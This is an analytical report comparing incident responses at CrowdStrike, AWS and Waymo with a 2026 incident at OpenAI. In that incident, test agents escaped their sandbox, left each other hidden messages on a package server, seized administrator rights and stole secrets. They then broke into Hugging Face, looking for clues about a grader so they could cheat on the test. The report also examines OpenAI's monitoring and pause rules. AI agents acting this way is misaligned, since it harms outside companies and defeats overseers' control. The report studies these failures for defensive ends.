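NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

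The update did not end the violations, but NHTSA's statement doesn't show that it had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA's count runs to November 2026, it includes roughly 37 school weeks after the update. Even if the weekly number of incidents had fallen by 70%, most would still have happened after the update. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met before and after it, and how many they passed.

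## CrowdStrike, 2024, and Amazon Web Services, 2025: recovery slower than the failure

Waymo could correct its cars with new software because the cars were still running and could download it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and many could not run long enough to download the correction. In October 2025, software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, erased the network address of a widely used database. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but services that depended on the database needed almost twelve more hours to recover.

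### How one unused field crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can track what other programs are doing and is harder for attackers to switch off. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

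CrowdStrike occasionally releases new versions of the sensor's code, but much more often it sends the sensor detection rules, which describe suspicious behaviour to look for. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told Congress in September 2024 that it had been sending these updates 10 to 12 times a day, to all customers at once (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

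In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition listed 21 pieces of information about each event, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got through testing.

A rule gives a pattern for each field, and a wildcard is a pattern that accepts anything. Suppose a rule has fields for a program, a user and a channel, but the code supplies only the program and the user. The rule works normally if it has a wildcard for the channel, because the software never has to look the channel up, but if it names a particular channel, the software has to look up a value that isn't there.

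CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in field 21, and none of the four rules of this type that it released in March and April used that field. On 19 July, it released two more rules, one of which required a specific value there. The validator, a program that checks rules before release, compared the new rule with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved it. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It didn't check the list's length, so it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

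CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company had relied on the validator, a stress test in March and the good record of the earlier rules. These were reasonable grounds for confidence in the first 20 fields, but nothing had tested the last one. CrowdStrike had also released the February version of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff, but the fault had no effect until a rule used the last field.

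### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike released the faulty rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of all Windows machines, an average of about 109,000 devices a minute. The disruption was large for such a small share of machines because many of CrowdStrike's customers run essential services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. Hospitals cancelled surgery, and some emergency call centres lost service. At a congressional hearing on the outage, one member cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

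Withdrawing the rule protected computers that came online later, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. They still had the faulty file on their disks, and the sensor loads early during startup to catch malware that also starts early. A computer could therefore restart, read the same rule and crash again before downloading the replacement.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to try restarting first, preferably with a network cable, because a wired computer connects sooner. If that failed, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Encrypted computers could also require a recovery key. For a virtual server in a data centre, staff could detach its disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file and put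 the disk back. Meyers told Congress that he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

At 15 minutes per computer, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would have taken more than 2 million hours. PYMNTS reports that companies spent "millions of manual labor hours" on the problem, although some computers recovered without an in-person visit.

CrowdStrike then found ways to automate the work. It produced a USB drive that deleted the file when a technician plugged it in, and on 22 July it introduced methods that needed no technician at the machine. It also added the file to its central list of known bad files, which could fix a repeatedly crashing computer if its network connection was good enough. Meyers said most of the recovery came after the company automated the repair.

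By the end of 24 July, the number of Windows sensors online was over 97% of what it had been before the update, and by the end of 29 July it was about 99%. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete by then. It had taken more than ten days, almost 200 times as long as withdrawing the rule.

These percentages make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include computers that never crashed. CrowdStrike did not say what share of its customers' computers had crashed. If a quarter had, up to 12% of the crashed computers could still have been down after five days, when 97% of all sensors were online.

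### How Amazon's software erased an address

*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) is AWS's own account of its outage. DynamoDB is a database service that AWS's customers and many of its other services use. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that converts names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS uses software to maintain DynamoDB's DNS records because there are hundreds of thousands of them and they change constantly as machines fail or AWS adds new ones.

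A program called the Planner monitors the machines and writes plans, which list the addresses that should be in the directory. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the plans. They run independently in different locations so that the others can continue if one fails. Late on 19 October 2025, two of the Enactors interfered with each other. The plan numbers in this timeline are illustrative.

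| Step | Enactor A | Enactor B | Plan in use for DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 10 is newer than the current plan, then runs into long delays | – | 9 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying | Installs plan 20 at every address | 20 |
| 3 | Installs plan 10, relying on its earlier check | Starts deleting old plans | 10 |
| 4 | – | Deletes plan 10 because it is so old | None |

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order. Enactor A's check was correct at the time but out of date when Enactor A installed the plan. The outage also depended on Enactor B deleting a plan without confirming that it was no longer in use.

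At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the DNS record for DynamoDB's main address in the region became empty, so programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from installing another plan, so people had to repair it. Engineers identified the DNS problem in 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began.

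AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition, even though only one region had failed. Cruise, by contrast, kept its driverless cars on the road after the San Francisco crash.

### Why restoring the address was not enough

The outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, so more than 80% of it came after engineers restored the address. The first delay was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Servers that were already running stayed up, but customers could not start new ones.

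EC2 tracks its physical servers with management software that holds a lease on each one and must renew it every few minutes using the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired, and EC2 could not place new virtual servers on physical servers without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each failed attempt went back into the queue.

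For example, suppose 1,000 servers request leases at the same moment. The software handles 100 requests a minute in order of arrival, and each request expires after five minutes, so it completes 500 in time. The other 500 expire but stay in the queue, and their servers add new requests behind them. The software spends the next five minutes on the expired requests, by which time the new ones have expired too. It could continue indefinitely without granting another lease. If engineers empty the queue and admit the remaining servers 250 at a time, the software can finish in five minutes.

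AWS's engineers eventually did something similar. They had no established procedure for this failure and tried several other measures first. At 4:14 a.m., they began limiting new requests and restarting the management software in parts, which cleared its queues. The software had renewed all the leases by 5:28.

New virtual servers could then start, but many had no working network connection because another system had a backlog of network settings to send out. It cleared the backlog at 10:36. Meanwhile, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, were testing new servers that did not yet have their settings. The balancers removed healthy equipment from service when these tests failed and put it back when later tests passed. The extra work slowed the testing system, which led other software to take still more capacity out of service. AWS's monitors detected the problem at 6:52,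 and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36.

Customers had trouble reporting the outage. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. This time it responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate users until 2:40 a.m. The last customers of Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, did not get their systems back until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, over 25 hours after AWS restored DynamoDB's address.

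In both outages, the harm outlasted the fault. If engineers at AWS, or AI agents helping them to diagnose the fault, had restored the address an hour earlier, fewer leases would have expired, the queue might never have become unmanageable, and the disruption could have ended several hours sooner.

### Staged release, rollback and limits on change

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group first, watches for problems, then widens the group. This limits how many people a bad change can reach before someone notices it. CrowdStrike now tests each rule on its own computers, then sends it to customers who have volunteered some of their machines as early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers can choose to wait longer for a rule or refuse it.

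If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty rule to 1% of customers' computers and paused, it might have crashed 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. Trying the rule first on a few of the company's own Windows machines would probably have exposed the fault and might have prevented all the customer crashes. Detecting rarer faults requires larger groups. If a fault crashes one computer in 10,000, a test on 1,000 computers will miss it about 90% of the time.

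Delaying updates to security software is risky, because attackers may strike before a customer has the new rule. Meyers acknowledged this risk for customers who delay updates. If each rule went to three groups with a two-hour pause between them, the last group would receive it four hours after the first. Most companies would probably accept a few hours' delay to avoid a crash on this scale, but the decision is harder when the rule protects against an attack already in progress. CrowdStrike cannot override a customer's choice to wait, even in an emergency.

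Automatic rollback means returning to the last working version without waiting for a person to decide. If software at CrowdStrike had detected computers dropping offline and withdrawn the rule, it could have shortened the 78 minutes. Computers that had already crashed would have needed to run the rollback themselves. For instance, a sensor could keep the previous set of rules and load it after two failed startups. According to a statement at the congressional hearing, after one of its updates crashed Windows machines in 2007, the security company Symantec built a way for computers to return to a working state by themselves.

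CrowdStrike's six findings cover checks, tests and staged release, but none concerns how to restore a crashed computer. When a congressman asked how the company would avoid such a difficult recovery in future, Meyers described customers' new control over when they receive updates. That control should make another such failure less likely, but it would not make crashed computers easier to repair.

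Neither staging nor rollback would have helped much with the race condition at AWS. The company described the fault as latent, meaning it was already in the running software, and the Enactors could not install any plan once the active one was gone. But a limit on how fast AWS's load balancers removed equipment could have reduced the damage they did, and the company is adding one.

Suppose ten servers each run at 60% of capacity, and faulty tests mark six as broken. If the balancer removes all six, the other four face 150% of the traffic they can handle. If it may remove only two, the remaining eight run at 75%, and customers notice nothing. If the tests are right and six servers really are broken, the limit keeps four of them in use, and about half of all requests fail. But removing all six would overload the other four, so in this example the limit still seems better.

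AWS is also changing how EC2 distributes network settings so that the system accepts less new work when its queue is long. This would make some customers wait or try again, but it should keep the whole system from falling behind.

### What the companies published

Both companies explained the technical fault within weeks, while US regulators took almost five months to explain the Flash Crash. The companies had an easier job because each could examine its own software and did not have to combine records from many firms.

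CrowdStrike published its first technical account, *Technical Details*, on 20 July, less than a day after the crash. AWS says it will publish a summary after any major outage and keep it available for at least five years. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* notes that AWS published its summary three days after the October outage, but took four months after a similar one in 2023.

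| Review | Time after the failure | What it explained | What it left out | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, preliminary | 5 days | The validator had approved a faulty rule | The mismatch between 20 and 21 fields | Promised staged release and more tests |
| CrowdStrike, full | 18 days | The mismatch, and why tests missed it | Why rules had gone to all customers at once | Staged release; checks on the number of fields |
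| AWS | 3 days | The race, and how the failure spread | Why one Enactor was so slow | Automation switched off; limits on removing equipment |

AWS later added to its account. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* attributes the slow Enactor to the three copies unexpectedly blocking one another. Craig Howard of AWS gave a talk about the outage at the company's annual conference. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures on the blog Surfing Complexity, judged the talk more insightful than anything AWS had previously published after an incident (*AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident*, 2025).

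The companies had good reasons to publish before they knew everything. CrowdStrike's customers needed to know whether they were under attack and how to repair their computers. Criminals were already exploiting the confusion, in one case with a fake recovery manual that installed software to steal data. Meyers said CrowdStrike issued its preliminary review so that everyone would understand what it knew at that point. Publishing early also let other software companies start checking their own products for similar faults.

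Hochstein objects that such reviews explain the fault but not how the company became vulnerable to it. In Surfing Complexity's *CrowdStrike* (2024), he pointed to two of the company's findings, one on testing rules in the sensor and one on staged release. The second is only that CrowdStrike should release each rule in stages, which is a remedy rather than an explanation. In a passage quoted in Elezea's *How we got here (it’s not a “root cause”, it’s the system)* (2024), Hochstein argues that people made "rational decisions based on the information they had at the time". Reviewers therefore have to reconstruct what those people knew and the constraints they faced.

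This is a fair criticism of CrowdStrike's review. The company already released its code in stages, so it must have decided, or assumed, that rules did not need the same care. Meyers gave part of the reason at the hearing two months after the outage, though the company could have included it in its August review. He said CrowdStrike had not treated rules as code because they contained only configuration information, and he did not believe that treating them as code was standard in the industry.

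It is also unclear whether CrowdStrike put speed before quality. The news site Semafor reported that almost two dozen former employees had accused it of doing so. The company denied the accusation in written answers to the committee, but did not give a number when asked how many complaints about quality control it had received from employees in the past year. A review of code and tests cannot show whether the accusation is true. CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to examine its code and release process, but did not promise in its August review to publish their conclusions.

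Joshua Burgin, writing in Calcalist, recommends the Five Whys for getting past the immediate fault to flawed processes and company culture. Amazon has used the method in its internal reviews. But the review AWS published leaves similar gaps, though its internal one may have covered more. The published review says that engineers had no procedure for restoring the leases, but it doesn't explain why, or why they took 2 hours and 44 minutes to switch off the automatic removal after detecting the problem. The blogger Vonng complains that AWS said too little about its identity service, which checks who may use what and probably helped to spread the failure.

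Hochstein is also concerned that repairing the causes of past incidents draws attention away from other risks. In Surfing Complexity's *The “CrowdStrike” approach to reliability work* (2024), he notes that neither the checks on rules nor the lack of staging had been the root cause of CrowdStrike's earlier incidents. A company that worked only from its previous reviews would have had no reason to fix either. Knight's narrow response to its 2011 loss illustrates the problem. The objection applies more to a check on the number of fields than to staged release, which can limit the damage from a bad rule whatever is wrong with it.

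The Pragmatic Engineer reports that improvements AWS made after its 2023 outage helped contain the one in 2025. But a DynamoDB failure in the same part of the United States had already spread to other AWS services in September 2015, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. The changes AWS announced in 2025 should prevent the same race condition and speed up recovery, but they do not make those services less dependent on DynamoDB.

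## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: warnings, detection and disclosure

The CrowdStrike and Amazon failures affected customers almost as soon as they began, but staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before it seriously affected another company. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and the agents left the isolated environment meant to contain them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, without being told to, they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

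Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from its own technical report, published on 26 August. Times here are in UTC.

### Warnings in May and June

The agents got their software from an internal package server, so they didn't need internet access. In May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate began leaving messages for one another on this server. By 26 May, some were using it to reach the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

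OpenAI does not identify this team or describe what it did next. Almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know about the message board or why it mattered. The team may have taken what it saw for an ordinary research problem, because models often find unintended ways to score well in training (known as reward hacking) and OpenAI's researchers routinely close the loopholes. A security engineer watching the same agent might have treated it as an intruder. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

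Also on 26 May, agents created files and programs on Hugging Face's site using login keys that some users had accidentally made public. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. It is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time, but a call to Hugging Face in May would have given both companies something to investigate.

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, gained administrator rights over the package server. The next warning came the following day, when a monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a scan of the internal network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were also using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

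Detection and diagnosis had both worked, at least in outline, within about a day. OpenAI does not explain the advice that followed. One plausible reason is that a hacking alarm during a hacking test can look like a normal part of the test. OpenAI had also switched off some of the agents' safeguards to measure everything the agents could do. But the package server was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, not a target in the test, and the responders had enough information to see that.

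The test continued, and 14 days later the agents broke into Hugging Face. Stopping it would have been much less disruptive than stopping trading at Knight Capital in 2012. Knight would have interrupted customers whose orders were going through normally, while OpenAI would have lost some computing time and received its test results later. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end a run, which suggests that this was not clear enough in June.

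### A partial repair in July

The agents used the package server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and signs that an intruder had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. They also removed the login many agents had shared, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software.

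This response was much stronger than the one in June, but it treated the problem as a break-in at one server. The leaders of the response did not know the significance of the messages, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the loss of the message board as a side effect of the rebuild. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

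Knight's repairs after its 2011 loss were similarly narrow. OpenAI had closed one route, but its agents still had the same tasks and reasons to look for help. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Anyone who knew about the internet access in May, the messages in June and the stolen administrator rights in July might well have expected the agents to try again, but OpenAI's account suggests that nobody in charge of the response knew about all three. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter summary published the same day says "should have". "Should have" seems right for 27 June, when responders had the main facts and only had to act on them.

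### From the alert to the shutdown

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert that started a full response came at 12:03 on 19 July, nearly eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, which led a monitoring tool to flag unusual use of the package server's credentials. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

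The timeline in OpenAI's report shows what happened while staff investigated.

| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Agents take full control of a machine underneath the package server |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | An agent creates a new administrator account |
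| 5 hours 34 minutes | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 12 hours 52 minutes | Responders delete the new administrator account |

Some of the delay is understandable, because responders linked the alert to ExploitGym only later and may not have known at first which activity to stop. But the agents gained more access every hour. The 956 secrets included the monitoring tool's credentials, and an intruder who can interfere with monitoring can make the rest of the response harder.

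Stopping the test did not stop every copy of the model. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had never intended to release. On 20 July, the company blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the research environment's outbound connections. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but OpenAI's account gives 25 July as the date when all training and use of the model ended. On 29 July, ten days after the first shutdown, staff found and shut down one remaining saved version. OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or task, which should help if its records of what is running are complete.

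### How Hugging Face caught the intrusion

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did, although it had not known about the tests. It uses a language model to separate real security alerts from the many harmless ones that a large website produces. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this software connected several signals and flagged the break-in. Staff then closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials that the agents might have taken.

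The agents had entered on a Saturday. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of connected machines). On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so staff probably didn't realise what was happening until about Monday.

One of the repairs suggests why. Hugging Face improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal would page someone within minutes on "any day of the week". Either the software had rated the weekend's signals too low, or a high rating had not reliably reached a person. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives some support to the first explanation by describing the agents' early probes as individually too weak to cross the thresholds for escalation. Automated triage helps only if the software raises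 the severity when weak signals add up, and if someone then receives the alert.

The agents' speed was only part of the difficulty. Most of their actions failed, the few that mattered looked much like the rest, and they were spread over several systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), excerpted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That is an average of fewer than three a minute, compared with 1,480 trades a second at Knight. One person could almost have read the agents' actions as they happened if they had arrived in a single list marked as an attack.

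CyberScoop judged that detection worked but came too late, because the agents had already read private data and stolen keys. That is a fair criticism of Hugging Face, though the company limited the damage. It later determined that the only customer content the agents had accessed was test solutions in five datasets and some search records. The criticism fits OpenAI less well, because its staff had detected parts of the problem early enough that they could have prevented the intrusion.

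### How the companies discovered they had the same incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they used or who had started them. It reported the attack to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that the company seemed to have caught the attack before the people behind it became involved. He reasonably concluded that defenders would have to be fast, although it turned out that no people were behind the attack.

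OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison, who compiled a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates this contact to 16 July.) Hugging Face's announcement had described agents that appeared to run on software for security research. OpenAI was running security tests with agents that had taken over one of OpenAI's servers less than two weeks before. OpenAI's report does not mention any check of its agents at that point.

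During routine clean-up on 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its own evidence.

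So each company held evidence that the other needed. It is not clear when Hugging Face found the server's name or whether it recognised the name as OpenAI's. If it had done both by 17 July, the companies could have matched their evidence in their first conversation, three days earlier than they did. Hugging Face's public disclosure may have helped them do this sooner, but OpenAI would have had to contact Hugging Face about the credentials anyway.

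### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link on 20 July and made it public on 21 July. This was fast once the company knew, whereas Cruise took a month to tell its federal regulator that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But OpenAI's first announcement left much unexplained. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions the day before because the investigation was still under way.

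Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July, with help from OpenAI. OpenAI's own contribution that week was an update to its earlier post, which Fortune (2026) described as seven bullet points. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published the full report 36 days after its first disclosure. CrowdStrike published its full review in 18 days, but it was explaining one faulty rule, while OpenAI had to trace the actions of many agents over several months and at several companies.

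The full report includes dates that are embarrassing for OpenAI, such as that of the 27 June advice. However, it concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI is separately reviewing how its staff respond to misbehaviour by models in training and testing. The decision to let the test continue therefore remains unexplained, although stopping the test might have prevented the intrusion. Hochstein made a similar complaint about CrowdStrike's review.

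### The 30-minute pause rule

On 18 August, OpenAI announced new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors examine agents' actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Simple detectors run constantly and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a concern.

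For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the test unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong, whereas on 27 June the test continued unless staff decided to stop it. The responders in June could not have shown that nothing was wrong, because the alert was real and they had confirmed its source. But the rule would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the port sweep as severe, and in August it was still working out which behaviours belonged in each class.

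The two 30-minute periods add up to an hour at most, plus the time needed to stop the activity. On 19 July, an hour from the first alert would have ended at 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. At the average rate Hugging Face recorded, agents would take about 160 actions in an hour, or roughly 1% of the total. However, the hour starts only when a monitor detects something, so an undetected intrusion could last for weeks without anyone breaking the rule.

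False alarms will determine whether staff can keep to the rule. Suppose a company carries out 100,000 runs a day, ten of which involve a serious violation. Its monitor catches all ten but also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless runs, producing about 100 false alarms. At half an hour each, the roughly 110 alerts would take about 55 hours of work a day. If staff could clear only half of the false alarms in time, they would have to pause about 50 harmless runs along with the ten dangerous ones. They might then start dismissing alerts too easily. OpenAI's report includes no false-alarm rate.

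OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Tests are a good place to try this because halting one by mistake harms no customers, though it can still be expensive. OpenAI reports that its new security measures have delayed its research, and the monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

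### Would the new monitoring have prevented the intrusion?

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored its internal coding agents and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitors did not run on the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI claims that the system it had in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

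That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor that read such a passage should have been able to flag it easily. Staff would also have had ample time in a day to apply the 30-minute rule.

But OpenAI tested its own monitor on an incident it had already studied. For its reviews of old records, OpenAI had used its investigators' findings to make the monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI does not make clear whether the version behind the one-day claim included those improvements. If it did, the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch an unfamiliar problem.

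Future agents may also be less open. Fortune (2026) notes that research, including work at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has found that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real motivations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their chain of thought. The monitors also examine actions, which gives some protection if the written reasoning is misleading.

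The claim is only about when staff would have been paged. They had already been paged on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and had decided to do nothing. Another page in July would have made a difference only if the new pause rule had been in force and people had followed it.

An outside group could test the monitor more convincingly by running it on a mix of old records, some harmless and some containing violations that OpenAI's engineers had not used to improve the monitor. The group could then report the violations the monitor missed and the false alarms it raised. This would not be a large step, because OpenAI had already let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour in this incident. OpenAI could also test the pause rule by staging a realistic alert without warning the staff on duty and measuring how long they took to stop the run.

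## Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack from agents' records

After stopping the agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to work out what hundreds of them had done and why. Hugging Face had logs of the activity on its machines, and OpenAI had transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. People could not have read all these records in the time available, so investigators had AI models do most of the reading.

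### How Hugging Face read its logs

Soon after detecting the break-in, Hugging Face had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents put the events in order, listed traces that could reveal the same intruder elsewhere, identified the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated actions that did damage from decoys. The company's full timeline sorts roughly 17,600 actions into 6,280 groups, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The timeline dates 7,677 of the actions (44%) to 11 July, the day of the break-in.

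Hugging Face claims that its AI analysts did in hours what would usually take days. It gave no measured comparison, but the claim is believable because reading 17,000 events at one minute each would take 283 hours, or most of a working week for a team of ten. Speed mattered most for identifying the stolen passwords and keys, because an intruder can use them until someone cancels them. A full explanation was less urgent, and Hugging Face published it 11 days after first announcing the attack.

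Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models for the analysis. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Using it also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it, though it does not object to safety filters in general.

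The outside researchers who later studied the attack at OpenAI also ran into filters, but OpenAI could give them a version of its model without the filters. Other providers could do something similar for security teams they had approved in advance, since a company has little time to apply once it is under attack.

### What the outside investigators read

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the attack from OpenAI's side. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers.

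The reconstruction used about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board that agents had set up on OpenAI's package server. The board held 1.2 million entries because agents had cut their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and about 65 years of full-time work for all of them. The investigators delegated most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, roughly $300 per transcript, and took no other payment.

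The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how this grader worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

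Hugging Face could not have learned the agents' motive from its own logs. In a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company also describes the attack as an attempt to cheat, but infers that the agents expected to find the test's datasets and solutions on its site. An intruder looking for solutions might open many of the same files as one looking for clues about the grader. Wijk and colleagues could distinguish these motives because they had the agents' written reasoning.

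### Testing whether the records were complete

To estimate what share of the transcripts they were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each message. It should find all 100 if the transcripts were complete, and about 50 if half were missing.

It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified the likely author but not the action, mostly because part of that agent's transcript was missing. It could not trace the remaining message.

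Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. The second figure comes from a sample of 100, so it could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The agents' computers also sometimes reset and erased recent activity, and a separate estimate found that this removed about 3 to 4% of what the agents had done after finding the board.

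This test could miss agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name and the investigators took their sample from the same board. The investigators did find agents communicating elsewhere, though their searches suggested that this was a small share of the total. Matching the transcripts against the actions in Hugging Face's logs would be a more independent check.

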